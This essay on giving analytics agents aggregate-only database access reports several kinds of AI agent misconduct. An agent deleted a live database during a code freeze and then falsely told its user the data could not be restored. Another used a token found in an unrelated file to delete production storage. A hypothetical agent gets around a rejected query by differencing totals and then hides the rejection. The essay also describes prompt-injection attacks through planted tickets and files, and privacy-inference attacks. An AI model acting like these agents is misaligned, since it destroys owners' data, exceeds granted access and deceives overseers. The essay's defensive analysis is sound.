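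In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) describes a planted-text attack that researchers at General Analysis demonstrated. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions, and the assistant follows them and copies private data to a place where the attacker can read it. The assistant can reach that data because it uses the developer's login, which ignores the usual limits on which rows a user may read.

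Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says no customer has reported such a leak. The company had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from writing the data back into the database. But Supabase warns that a read-only agent can still reveal private data in other ways. A login that could read only the tickets would have kept the rest of the database private.

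Under a stricter rule that David C relays from an online discussion, a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent that reads `requests`, which anyone can write to, would then lose access to nearly everything else. An agent that reads `daily_usage` could keep its access, because the company computed every value in it.

### How much one session can disclose

David C describes the worst case of prompt injection as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent whose only tool is a database login, this gives a simple bound. Let *R* be all the data the login can read, and *D* the data that one compromised session discloses. Then:

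*D* ⊆ *R*

The session can't disclose anything that the login can't read. This limit doesn't depend on which model the company uses or how clever the attacker is. It also doesn't weaken during a long conversation, as instructions can. When Wang and colleagues made a series of harmless requests before a forbidden one, Google's BigQuery agent complied with the forbidden one in 24% of tests, though Databricks' agent never did.

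If the writing assistant's agent can read `requests`, *R* includes who asked for help, when, and exactly what they typed. If it can read only `daily_usage`, *R* is three rows of dates, countries and counts. The difference grows as the company does. With a million requests a day from 50 countries, a year's log has 365 million rows and the daily table has at most 18,250. An attacker who copied the entire daily table would learn how fast the company was growing in each country, which a competitor might pay for, but wouldn't see any individual requests.

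The bound covers only the database login. If the agent also has tools to search company documents or read Slack channels, *R* has to include everything the agent can reach through them. *R* also has to include anything the agent can open with a password it finds, which is another reason to keep the agent out of logs that might contain passwords.

Old conversations are a second gap. An employee with wider access may paste ten rows of the log into a thread, and the agent can repeat them to someone else without querying the database. Levine and colleagues at Datadog, a monitoring company, found email addresses in both the prompts and the answers of the company's own agents. Because people can sometimes work out individual values from totals, a company also has to count anything that can be inferred from *R* as disclosed.

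An outside attacker also needs a way to get the data out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a means of sending data to the attacker. Taking away the raw log removes much of the private data and untrusted text that the agent can reach. Restricting the agent's replies to an internal channel makes it harder to send data out, but may not be enough if the replies can contain links. Tenable's researchers warned that an attacker could have made Google's assistant put sensitive data in a link.

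### Runaway queries

A badly written join can pair every row of one table with every row of another. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an open-source agent called LAMBDA did this with two tables of 13.8 million rows each, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. It had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. The same mistake with the writing assistant's 18,250-row daily table would produce about 333 million pairs, which is wasteful but manageable for a data warehouse.

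An agent limited to small tables can still run thousands of queries that each use little compute. Wang and colleagues also wrote requests that led agents in circles or down many unpromising paths. The first kind succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks' agent and none on BigQuery's, and the second kind in 76% and 16%. Much of the cost of such a search comes from the model's own processing, so a company needs a limit on steps or spending as well as a time limit on each query.

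### Altered and deleted data

SQL has separate permissions for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. `GRANT SELECT`, the command that gave the agent access to `daily_usage`, allows only reading. An agent with only that permission on the raw log can't delete rows from it, while an agent with full rights to `daily_usage` can empty the table. The company could rebuild the daily table from the log, but not the reverse.

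A well-known incident shows how much write access matters, although it involved a coding agent, not an analytics agent. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it still had the technical ability to delete the data. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The deletion would have failed if the agent's credentials had allowed no changes to the live database.

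The second incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data from backups kept elsewhere and introduced delayed deletion, according to Particle News.

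A read-only database login wouldn't have protected PocketOS's data, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database. According to bubbles.town's summary of the founder's account, the token the agent used was created for adding and removing web domains but could also delete live storage. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion. Read-only access therefore protects data only if no other credential the agent can find lets it change or delete that data.

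It would not have mattered in either case whether the agent read raw rows or totals. An analytics agent rarely needs to change data, so a company can give it read-only access and lose little, whether or not that access includes raw logs.

### Decisions based on a wrong number

Wang and colleagues give the example of a planted file with the instruction "multiply all revenue by 1.5". When they tested planted documents that contradicted the data, the attack succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks' agent and 84% on BigQuery's. Yet Databricks' agent blocked nearly all of their attempts to make it take forbidden actions or reveal protected data.

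Limiting the agent to aggregates doesn't help here, because an agent with only that access is still supposed to report figures like total revenue. Restricting who can add documents for the agent to read would have helped if the agent was manipulated, but it makes no difference if the error is the agent's own.

The reader may not notice either kind of error, especially in Slack, where, as Peng and Zhao point out, an answer may be just one or two figures without a dashboard's trend lines and related metrics. Suppose the writing assistant earns $2 million a year, the agent reports $3 million, and the company signs a lease on a bigger office. The agent has revealed no customer's data, changed no table and cost a few cents to run, but the company still has to pay the rent after someone corrects the figure.

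## What aggregate tables still reveal about individuals

An agent that can read only `daily_usage` can't read the log, but someone may still be able to work out part of the log's contents from that table. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* distinguishes access controls, which determine what data a user may read, from inference controls, which are meant to stop people from deducing confidential facts from the statistics they are allowed to read. Limiting an agent to aggregates is an access control, and it protects individuals only if the aggregates reveal little about them.

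### Groups of one

A colleague who knows that u58 is the company's only customer in Iceland can read every number in the Icelandic row of `daily_usage` as a fact about u58. If the data team adds average spending for November, the Icelandic average will be $60, which is what u58 paid.

Adding dimensions to an aggregate table creates more rows that describe a single person. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) cites a medical database in which ten characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. An aggregate table grouped by those ten characteristics would nearly reproduce the individual records.

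When a table gives the total for a group of two, each member can subtract their own figure to get the other's. A group of any size can expose its members if they all have the same value. Suppose a table shows that 12 people at a law firm have accounts and that all 12 asked for help with a CV last month. Anyone who knows that a particular lawyer there has an account can tell that she asked for this help.

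### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the company requires every total to cover at least ten customers. A sales manager asks the agent how much enterprise customers spent this year, then asks for the same figure excluding healthcare customers.

| group | customers | spending |
|---|---|---|
| all enterprise customers | 11 | $540,000 |
| enterprise customers outside healthcare | 10 | $495,000 |

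Suppose an agent queries a database for the total spending of all enterprise customers, then for the same total excluding healthcare. The database returns both totals because each group is large enough. But the company has only one enterprise customer in healthcare, a hospital, so the difference between the totals shows that the hospital spent $45,000, even though the database would have blocked a direct query about it.

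Statisticians call this differencing. It requires exact totals for two groups that differ by one known customer, and a manager could easily do it by accident, for example by removing healthcare from a chart to see whether it distorts the trend.

A larger minimum would block this pair of questions, but Denning and colleagues showed that a questioner can usually find others. In their example, a database of 12 university employees answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. The upper limit is there because anyone could otherwise subtract the total for 11 people from the total for all 12. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. To find her salary, a questioner splits the staff into two large groups and then adds "or is a female computer science professor" to each:

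| group | people | total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| men | 7 | $104,000 |
| women | 5 | $90,000 |
| men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The men and women together earn $194,000. With the extra condition, the two groups add up to $209,000, because they count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Dodd therefore earns $15,000.

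Denning and colleagues call the filter that splits the staff, here "men", a general tracker. The same tracker works for every group whose statistics the database withholds, and the questioner needs no prior knowledge of the data. The method works only if the database gives exact answers, lets users combine filters with AND, OR and NOT, and stays unchanged while the questioner works. If the database holds *n* people and the minimum group size is *k*, the tracker must match between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* of them. With 10,000 customers and a minimum of ten, the tracker can be any filter that matches between 20 and 9,980 customers, so almost any ordinary filter would do.

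Setting the minimum group size above a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but it also blocks most queries. Denning and colleagues found that related methods often still work. They concluded that a database can't keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user defines.

### Rebuilding the data from many answers

Adding small errors to aggregate counts doesn't necessarily protect individuals. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Dinur and Nissim considered a database with one secret bit per person, such as whether each of 10,000 accounts has ever asked a medical question. A questioner can pick any group of accounts and learn approximately how many of them have. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, a computer can recover nearly all the bits in a practical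 amount of time. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so errors of two or three would not protect the accounts.

Suppose a questioner guesses which of 10,000 accounts asked a medical question and is wrong about 1,000 of them. The questioner picks about half the accounts at random, counts how many asked a medical question according to the guess, and compares that count with the database's answer. Some of the mistakes cancel out, but the guess will typically miss the true count by around a dozen. If the database's answer is accurate to within two, the mismatch will usually be obvious. After enough random groups, only guesses that are right about nearly everyone still fit the database's answers. The actual method is much faster than testing guesses one at a time.

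The questioner needs very many answers about groups that cut across the accounts in arbitrary ways. `daily_usage` has far too few rows to provide them. An agent that can request any total from the log might come close to getting enough, because it can form thousands of nearly random groups by filtering on the digits of an account number or the second of a sign-up time. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of the result, that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will inevitably destroy privacy.

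### Stored tables and totals on request

InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* distinguishes a database that stores only statistics, such as census tables, from an ordinary database that people query for statistics. `daily_usage` is the first kind. A log that people can query only for totals, such as one behind Snowflake's aggregation policies, is the second.

The data team can check stored tables in full before the agent gets access. Each total is an equation about the underlying customers, and software can test whether the equations together determine any customer's value. If they don't, asking more questions can't change that, because every answer comes from the same tables. The team can therefore calculate in advance the most that a compromised session could disclose from the tables.

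Checking whether an aggregate table reveals anything about individuals has to include comparing it with earlier versions. Suppose a customer closes an account, and the team deletes that customer's rows from the log and rebuilds the past year's totals. Anyone who kept the old table can subtract the new totals from the old ones and recover the deleted customer's figures. A new table also needs checking against all the existing ones, since two tables that reveal nothing about individuals separately may do so when combined.

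No such check is possible when the database calculates new totals on request. Whether an answer is safe depends on what the person asking already knows, including what colleagues have found out. If one manager asks for the total for all 11 enterprise customers and another asks for the total for the ten outside healthcare, together they can work out the healthcare customer's figure. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, pointed out that even sophisticated access controls had "no notion of a history of information already given out". With an ordinary grant, the database still checks whether the user may read the table, not what the user has already learned from it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about analytics agents, whose legitimate queries can together disclose information in a way that access control misses.

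Automation makes this worse. A person who wanted to use a tracker in 1979 had to understand the method and work out the queries. *QuerySnout* (2022) describes software that finds attacks automatically. It starts with sets of queries, keeps the ones that best reveal a target's secret attribute, and varies them over many rounds. It found attacks on Diffix, a commercial system that answers questions about private data, and on TableBuilder, which Australia's statistics office uses. These attacks matched the best ones experts had designed by hand, and often beat them. In *QueryCheetah* (2024), Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye made the search 18 times faster and used it to get around improvised defences. Owners can use such software to test their systems before opening them to an agent.

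An analytics agent might also use differencing when nobody intends harm. Suppose the manager asks what the hospital spends, and the database rejects the query because the group is too small. An agent that keeps trying new queries, as OpenAI's does after an empty result, could well request the total with and without healthcare, then report $45,000 without mentioning that the first query was rejected.

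A company could use a model to detect combinations of queries that reveal protected information. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to consider the conversation so far before it writes SQL, and to refuse if the next answer would complete a forbidden inference. In one of their examples, users may not learn which students have learning disabilities. The model has to recognise patterns such as the complement query, where a user asks for all students and then for those without a disability. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that fixed rules miss complicated inferences and block many harmless questions. But a model that checks only one conversation can't catch someone who asks the second question in a new one, or has a colleague ask it.

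### Minimum sizes, hidden cells and overlap limits

A minimum group size is the simplest defence and prevents groups of one, but it also hides small groups from the company. With a minimum of ten users, `daily_usage` would have no row for Iceland, so a company that had just started selling there couldn't see whether anyone was using the product. The data team could report by week or by region instead, which would bring some of those users back into the totals but lose detail.

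People can often work out a missing number from the others. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that puts 70% in the "low" frustration category and 29% in "medium". The report leaves out "high" because the group is too small, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation.

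To prevent this, the data team has to hide further numbers. Suppose it wants to publish how many customers the company has by sector and region:

| sector | north | south | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| healthcare | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| retail | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| total | 29 | 54 | 83 |

Only the 3 is below the minimum of ten. If the team hides it, a reader can recover it by subtracting 17 from 20. If the team hides the 17 as well, the reader can still recover the 3 by subtracting 14 and 12 from 29. The team also has to hide both retail figures, and then a reader can tell only that the number of northern healthcare customers is between 0 and 15. Protecting the 3 therefore removes four of the six figures in the body of the table. An agent that can read only this table can't compare retail in the north and south, even though both groups met the minimum.

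A limit on overlap between groups would block the hospital example. The two groups of enterprise customers share ten members, so a rule that allowed at most five would block the second question. But ordinary analysis often involves overlapping groups, such as this month's customers and this quarter's, so the rule would also block many harmless questions, and which ones it blocked would depend on what people had asked earlier. The database would also have to record every answer and count all users' questions together, in case two users shared their results.

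Even a strict limit on queries may not hide what one person spent. Suppose the database allows queries only about pairs of customers, and no two pairs can share more than one customer. For the three customers who spent $12, $18 and $60 in November, the pair totals are $30, $72 and $78. The customer in both the $30 and $72 pairs must have spent half of 30 + 72 − 78, which is $12.

### Adding noise

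Differential privacy gives up exact answers instead. The database adds random noise to its results, calibrated so that no single record makes much difference to what anyone sees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*:

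Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing a record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small extra probability δ. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose the company publishes its number of enterprise customers and wants to hide whether the hospital is one of them. It sets δ to zero and ε to about 0.69, which makes e^ε equal to 2. One way to meet the definition is to publish the true count with probability 1/3, and a count that is one too high or one too low with probability 1/6 each. The probability halves with each further step from the true count, so counts that are two too high or two too low have probability 1/12 each.

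| published count | probability with the hospital (true count 11) | probability without it (true count 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

No published count is more than twice as likely if the hospital is a customer as if it isn't, or vice versa. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the hospital was a customer should raise that to 67% after seeing a count of 11. The twofold limit holds even if the person already knows all ten of the other customers, which makes it a much stronger guarantee than a minimum group size. The published count differs from the true count by 1.33 on average.

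Noise on spending has to be larger, because one customer can change the total by much more than one. If the company caps each customer's contribution at $50,000, the same ε requires an average error of about $72,000. That would hide the hospital's $45,000, but it would also make the $540,000 total much less useful, since the average error would be about 13%. If the company had 10,000 such customers with a total of about $490 million, the same error would be around 0.015%, which is small enough for most uses.

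The protection weakens with every new answer because the ε values add up. After ten separately randomised counts, the limit of 2 becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The owner therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop giving new answers once it is used up. Unlike a daily cap on how much data an agent may read, this budget doesn't reset each day. An agent that tries several versions of every query would use it up quickly.

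Stored tables avoid much of this problem. Anything calculated from a differentially private result stays equally private, so the data team can add noise to a table once and let the agent query it any number of times. The team should mention the noise in the table's description so that the agent doesn't mistake it for an error when the country figures don't quite add up to the total.

### What metadata can disclose

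Rules about query results don't automatically cover the metadata an agent uses to write its queries. If the enterprise table has a `customer_name` column, an index of column values like Finch's would list the hospital even if every query had to cover at least ten customers. A list of values is in effect an aggregate with a minimum group size of one, because it includes any value that appears in at least one row.

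Sample rows in a table's description expose individuals directly, because they are real records that somebody copied there. Summary statistics in a data catalogue can be as bad, because the highest value in a salary column is somebody's salary. Table names can also reveal sensitive information. An employee who asks the agent what tables exist and sees `layoffs_january_draft` learns that layoffs may be planned for January without reading a row.

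The data team can list only values that enough customers share, use made-up sample rows, and hide the names of tables that the agent can't query. These measures reduce coverage because the agent will get more rare values wrong in its filters. It also can't tell the user whom to ask for access to a table it doesn't know exists.

### Clio and later systems

AI companies have tried to apply aggregation to text, which is much harder to protect than counts. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a system for studying how people use its Claude models without analysts reading their conversations. The paper describes four layers of protection. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again without private details,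 and a final check removes any description that still contains them.

Tamkin and colleagues thought that differential privacy would be difficult to apply to free text, so they measured how often private information leaked. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The grader correctly classified about 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples. This is good evidence that private details rarely get through by accident, but nobody in the test was trying to extract them.

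Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an attacker could use Clio's output to identify a target's disease. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset and added invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the sample. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed without Clio's output. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 17% of targets but was right every time.

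The minimum group size failed because the attacker had written all the other entries in the group. The final check also failed. Across four model families, it flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score.

The attack was much less effective in larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

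Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations using only aggregated results. Some questions that had worked on public conversations sorted the real ones into misleading categories, and these mistakes were harder to find because nobody could read the conversations.

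Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The researchers couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases particular to that project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

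Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because an outsider wouldn't know a study's questions or dates in advance, and random sampling from so much traffic would select few of them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. The risk to any one user is probably small at this scale. But Anthropic argues that an attack would be difficult without giving a mathematical limit on what the descriptions can reveal.

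Urania, a system from Google Research, limits how much any single conversation can affect its results. It adds noise to the size of each group of conversations and to counts of keywords from a fixed list, and the model that writes the group descriptions receives only the keywords. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues went from their weakest privacy setting to their strictest, the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting has a total ε of about 5, which allows a result to be roughly 150 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. Because the limit applies to each conversation rather than each person, someone who has had hundreds of conversations gets weaker protection.

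In practice, noise can help protect privacy even when the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. Annamalai and colleagues tried the cautious version of their attack on Urania with ε set to 25, which guarantees almost no privacy. With Claude models, the attack's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% on Clio.

OpenAI took a simpler approach when it studied how people use ChatGPT. According to Annamalai and colleagues, its software removes personal details, sorts conversations into categories that researchers chose in advance, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think that planting conversations could still help an attacker get around that minimum, but they haven't tested this. The output contains counts, not descriptions, so it can't include a sentence from someone's conversation. But with preset categories, researchers can't discover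 uses of ChatGPT that they didn't think to list.

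## Which questions aggregate tables cannot answer

An aggregate table that reveals nothing about u58 can't answer questions about u58, so protecting individuals reduces the range of questions the table can answer. Some questions are obviously unanswerable, such as what Icelanders wrote, because `daily_usage` has no column for request text. Others look answerable because they are about users and the table has a column called `users`.

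### Two logs with the same daily counts

An aggregate table can answer a question only if every raw log that would produce the same table gives the same answer. Suppose a table shows three active users on Monday and three on Tuesday, and a manager asks how many different people were active over the two days. At least two logs fit the table:

| | Monday | Tuesday | different users |
|---|---|---|---|
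| log 1 | A, B, C | B, C, D | 4 |
| log 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 |
| daily table | 3 | 3 | 4 or 3 |

The daily table is the same in both cases, so no person, formula or language model, however capable, can determine from it alone whether the answer is four or three.

Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010), in *Views and Queries*, call this property determinacy. Stored results *V* determine the answer to a question *Q* if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂:

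*V*(*D*₁) = *V*(*D*₂) implies *Q*(*D*₁) = *Q*(*D*₂)

Here *V* gives the daily counts and *Q* gives the number of different users. The two logs have the same *V* but different *Q*, so this one pair proves that daily counts don't determine the number of different users.

Nash and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in privacy, where a database owner wants to be sure that the published views don't determine an answer that should stay secret. Privacy needs a stricter test than coverage, though, because a table can reveal a lot about a secret answer without determining it.

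Determinacy must hold for every possible database, but the figures in a particular table can sometimes answer a question without it. In `daily_usage`, Iceland had one user on one day that week, so its weekly count is exactly one. Canada had two users on 23 November and two on 24 November, so an agent could truthfully tell the manager that Canada had between two and four different users that week. But for a 30-day month with 10,000 users every day, the same reasoning gives a range from 10,000 to 300,000, which is too wide to be useful.

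The non-Truman model uses a similar test to decide which queries to run, and no program can settle every case of that test either. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015) proves this even for conjunctive queries, which are simple queries that only match and join rows, if databases may be infinite. The problem is easier for aggregates of a single table, such as `daily_usage`. *On the content of materialized aggregate views* gives reasonably fast algorithms that find how to compute the answer from stored aggregates whenever the aggregates contain enough information.

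### Sums, averages and medians

Some daily figures combine into a correct weekly figure and others don't. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, divide the functions that produce such figures into distributive, algebraic and holistic ones. Suppose the writing assistant records how many seconds each answer took, and consider two possible logs:

| | Monday | Tuesday | both days |
|---|---|---|---|
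| log 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 7, 11 | 1, 5, 7, 9, 11 |
| log 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 11 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 11 |
| count | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| sum | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| average | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| median | 5 | 9 | 7 in log 1, 6 in log 2 |

Sums are distributive, so the total can be computed from the daily results alone. Daily sums of 15 and 18 give the correct total of 33. Counts, minimums and maximums are distributive too.

The average is algebraic, meaning it can be computed from a fixed number of stored figures, in this case the sum and count for each day. Dividing the total sum, 33, by the total count, 5, gives the true average of 6.6. The daily averages alone aren't enough, since the average of 5 and 9 is 7.

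The median is holistic, which means no fixed number of stored figures per day is always enough to compute it across several days. Two logs can have the same count, sum, average and median on each day but different overall medians. Storing each day's minimum as well would distinguish some of these pairs, but not all.

Counting distinct users is also holistic. To tell which of Tuesday's users are new, the software needs a list of Monday's users, and that list has no fixed length. An agent can easily miss this because `requests` and `users` are both whole-number columns in `daily_usage`. The SQL for summing either column looks the same, but only the `requests` total is reliable.

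### When stored figures add up

In 1997 Lenz and Shoshani set out three conditions for summing stored figures correctly. The groups must not overlap, together they must cover all the data, and the measure must make sense to add. *A Cube Algebra with Comparative Operations* (2022) also requires the first two conditions for combining the results of a distributive function.

Topic counts add up to more than the number of requests if topics overlap, as when the writing assistant files a request to translate a contract under both "legal" and "translation". Time periods can overlap too. Gray and colleagues note that days fit into weeks but weeks don't fit into months. Weekly totals can't give a total for November 2026, for example, because the week that began on Monday 30 November has one day in November and six in December.

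Coverage fails if the nightly program drops requests from unknown countries. The country totals then add up to less than the true total, and nothing in the table shows the gap. *A Formal Framework of Aggregation* (Lenz and Thalheim, 2009) also treats the absence of missing values as a condition for using the standard aggregate functions.

Some measures can be meaningfully added across one dimension but not another. If a company has 500 subscribers in Canada and 20 in Iceland, it has 520 in the two countries. But if it has 500 subscribers on Monday and 510 on Tuesday, it doesn't have 1,010 over the two days.

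Rates don't add up along any dimension, and averaging them is usually wrong too. Suppose 10 of 100 free-plan requests and 10 of 1,000 paid-plan requests fail:

| plan | requests | errors | error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| paid | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| both | 1,100 | 20 | 1.8% |

A table that holds only each plan's error rate cannot give the overall error rate, which also depends on how many requests each plan received. Suppose one plan received 100 requests and had a 10% error rate, while another received 1,000 and had a 1% error rate. The overall rate is about 1.8%. Averaging the two rates gives 5.5%, about three times the true figure, because it weights both plans equally. Without the request counts, the overall rate could be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

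The data team can avoid this by storing the two numbers behind each rate. Performify, an agency that set up an analytics agent for an online shop, gives the agent a table with one row per sales channel per day and separate columns for revenue and refunds. An example query for the agent calculates the refund rate by dividing total refunds by total revenue. But the revenue column already excludes refunds. If the shop sells £100 of goods and refunds £20, the query returns 25%, while many people would expect 20%. Because the table stores both amounts, the team can switch to the other definition without going back to individual orders.

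### What the daily table loses

For each of these questions, different logs could produce the same `daily_usage` table and give different answers:

| question | what the table lacks |
|---|---|
| Do people stop using the product after an error? | the order of events |
| What did u17 do after the failed request? | one person's path through the product |
| How many requests arrived between midnight and 6 a.m.? | a grouping by hour |
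| Which requests took more than ten minutes? | rare individual cases |
| How many users had at least one successful request? | counts under a new definition |
| Why did the error rate rise? | causes that nobody stored as dimensions |

A changed definition can make years of stored figures useless for comparison. Suppose the company decides to count only people with at least one successful request as users. On 23 November, `daily_usage` shows three Canadian requests, two users and one error. The new count is two if the error happened to the person who made two requests, or one if it happened to the person who made only one, but the table doesn't show who had the error. The log shows that u17 had the error and also a successful request, so the answer is two. To apply the new definition to past years, the team needs logs from those years, which it may have deleted.

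Aggregate tables hide rare cases. A fault that breaks 50 of a day's million requests raises the error rate by 0.005 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Someone with the raw log might see at once that all 50 users had attached the same type of file.

A missing dimension can be worse, because the remaining figures may suggest the wrong explanation. Suppose the company's errors looked like this:

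| | free plan | paid plan | all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
| November | 72 of 800 (9%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) |

The error rate fell on both plans, but the overall rate rose from 1.9% to 7.3% because free users, whose requests fail more often, made most of the requests in November. An agent whose table lacks the plan column has only the overall rate, and might attribute the rise to a software update released that month. Adding the plan column would correct this mistake but wouldn't explain why free users' requests fail more often.

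### The cost of storing more

The data team could store more groupings in advance. Each grouping includes or omits each dimension, so ten dimensions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible groupings. Storing each one by hour, day, week and month, as well as for the whole period, brings the total to 5,120.

Gray and colleagues proposed a database operation called the cube, which calculates the totals for every grouping at once. If the dimensions have *C*₁, *C*₂, ..., *C*ₙ possible values, the cube has up to (*C*₁ + 1) × (*C*₂ + 1) × ... × (*C*ₙ + 1) rows, where the extra value in each dimension stands for "all". In their example, a table of sales for two car models in three colours over three years has 18 rows, and its cube has 48. Ten dimensions with ten values each would allow 11¹⁰ rows, or about 26 billion.

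The most detailed grouping in such a table has ten billion possible combinations. If a company had a million requests a day, spread evenly across those combinations, nearly every row would describe a single request. Real requests cluster around common combinations, but many rows would probably still describe only one.

*Extending Practical Pre-Aggregation in On-Line Analytical Processing* (Pedersen, Jensen and Dyreson, 1999) says that storing every combination of aggregates is infeasible, and describes systems that store selected ones and calculate others from them. This works well for sums, because the totals in the most detailed grouping can be added to get the totals for all the coarser ones. It doesn't work for holistic functions, such as medians and counts of distinct users. For those, Gray and colleagues knew of no more efficient way than updating every grouping from the original rows.

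Even all 1,024 groupings wouldn't show how many different people used the product in Canada or Iceland, since anyone who used it in both would appear in both counts. With 50 countries, a manager could ask about more than a quadrillion combinations.

### Sketches

Software can estimate some of these lost counts from sketches, which are small summaries of the data. Sketches are mergeable if software can combine them without the original rows.

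HyperLogLog is a widely used sketch for counting distinct users. It converts each user's ID into a string of zeros and ones that looks random but is always the same for that ID. About half of these strings start with a zero, a quarter start with two zeros, and one in 1,024 starts with ten. If the longest run of zeros at the start of any string that day is ten, there were probably about a thousand distinct users. Someone who comes back 50 times produces the same string each time, so repeat visits don't affect the result.

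One unusual string could badly distort an estimate based on a single run, so HyperLogLog uses part of each string to sort users into groups, stores the longest run for each group, and combines the stored numbers with a kind of average. With *m* groups, the typical error is about 1.04/√*m*. A sketch with 2,048 groups has a typical error of about 2.3% and takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, even for a day with millions of users.

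To merge two days' sketches, the software keeps the larger number for each group. If a tiny sketch with four groups holds 3, 1, 2, 0 for Monday and 1, 4, 2, 1 for Tuesday, the merged sketch is 3, 4, 2, 1. This is the same sketch the software would have built from both days' users together, so it doesn't count anyone twice. If `daily_usage` had a column of sketches, the agent could estimate the number of different users for any range of dates and any set of countries.

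The agent has to merge the sketches, however. If it converts each one to a number and adds them up, it repeats the original mistake. Estimates of overlap are also less reliable. To estimate how many of Monday's users returned on Tuesday, the agent adds the two daily estimates and subtracts the merged one. If each day had about 100,000 users, the result could easily be wrong by several thousand, which would hide an overlap of 2,000.

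Similar sketches exist for medians. None of them recovers the order of events or a dimension that the nightly program dropped.

Sketches also weaken privacy. Someone who can read a sketch and calculate u58's string can compare the string's opening run with the number stored for u58's group. If u58's run is longer, u58 wasn't active that day. If the two are equal and there were few users, u58 probably was active. The team can reduce this risk by mixing a secret value into the conversion, or by giving the agent only the estimates and not the sketches.

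### Answering a nearby question

An agent that can't answer a question from its tables may answer a similar one instead. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks which road junctions have the highest fatality rate. An agent may rank them by total fatalities, which would put busy junctions near the top even if they were fairly safe per car.

Suppose the writing assistant's manager asks whether people leave after an error. With only `daily_usage`, the agent might notice that Canada had one error on Monday and two users on both days, and reply that errors don't seem to drive people away. But those are totals for a country, so the agent can't use them to tell whether u63, whose only request that week failed, came back.

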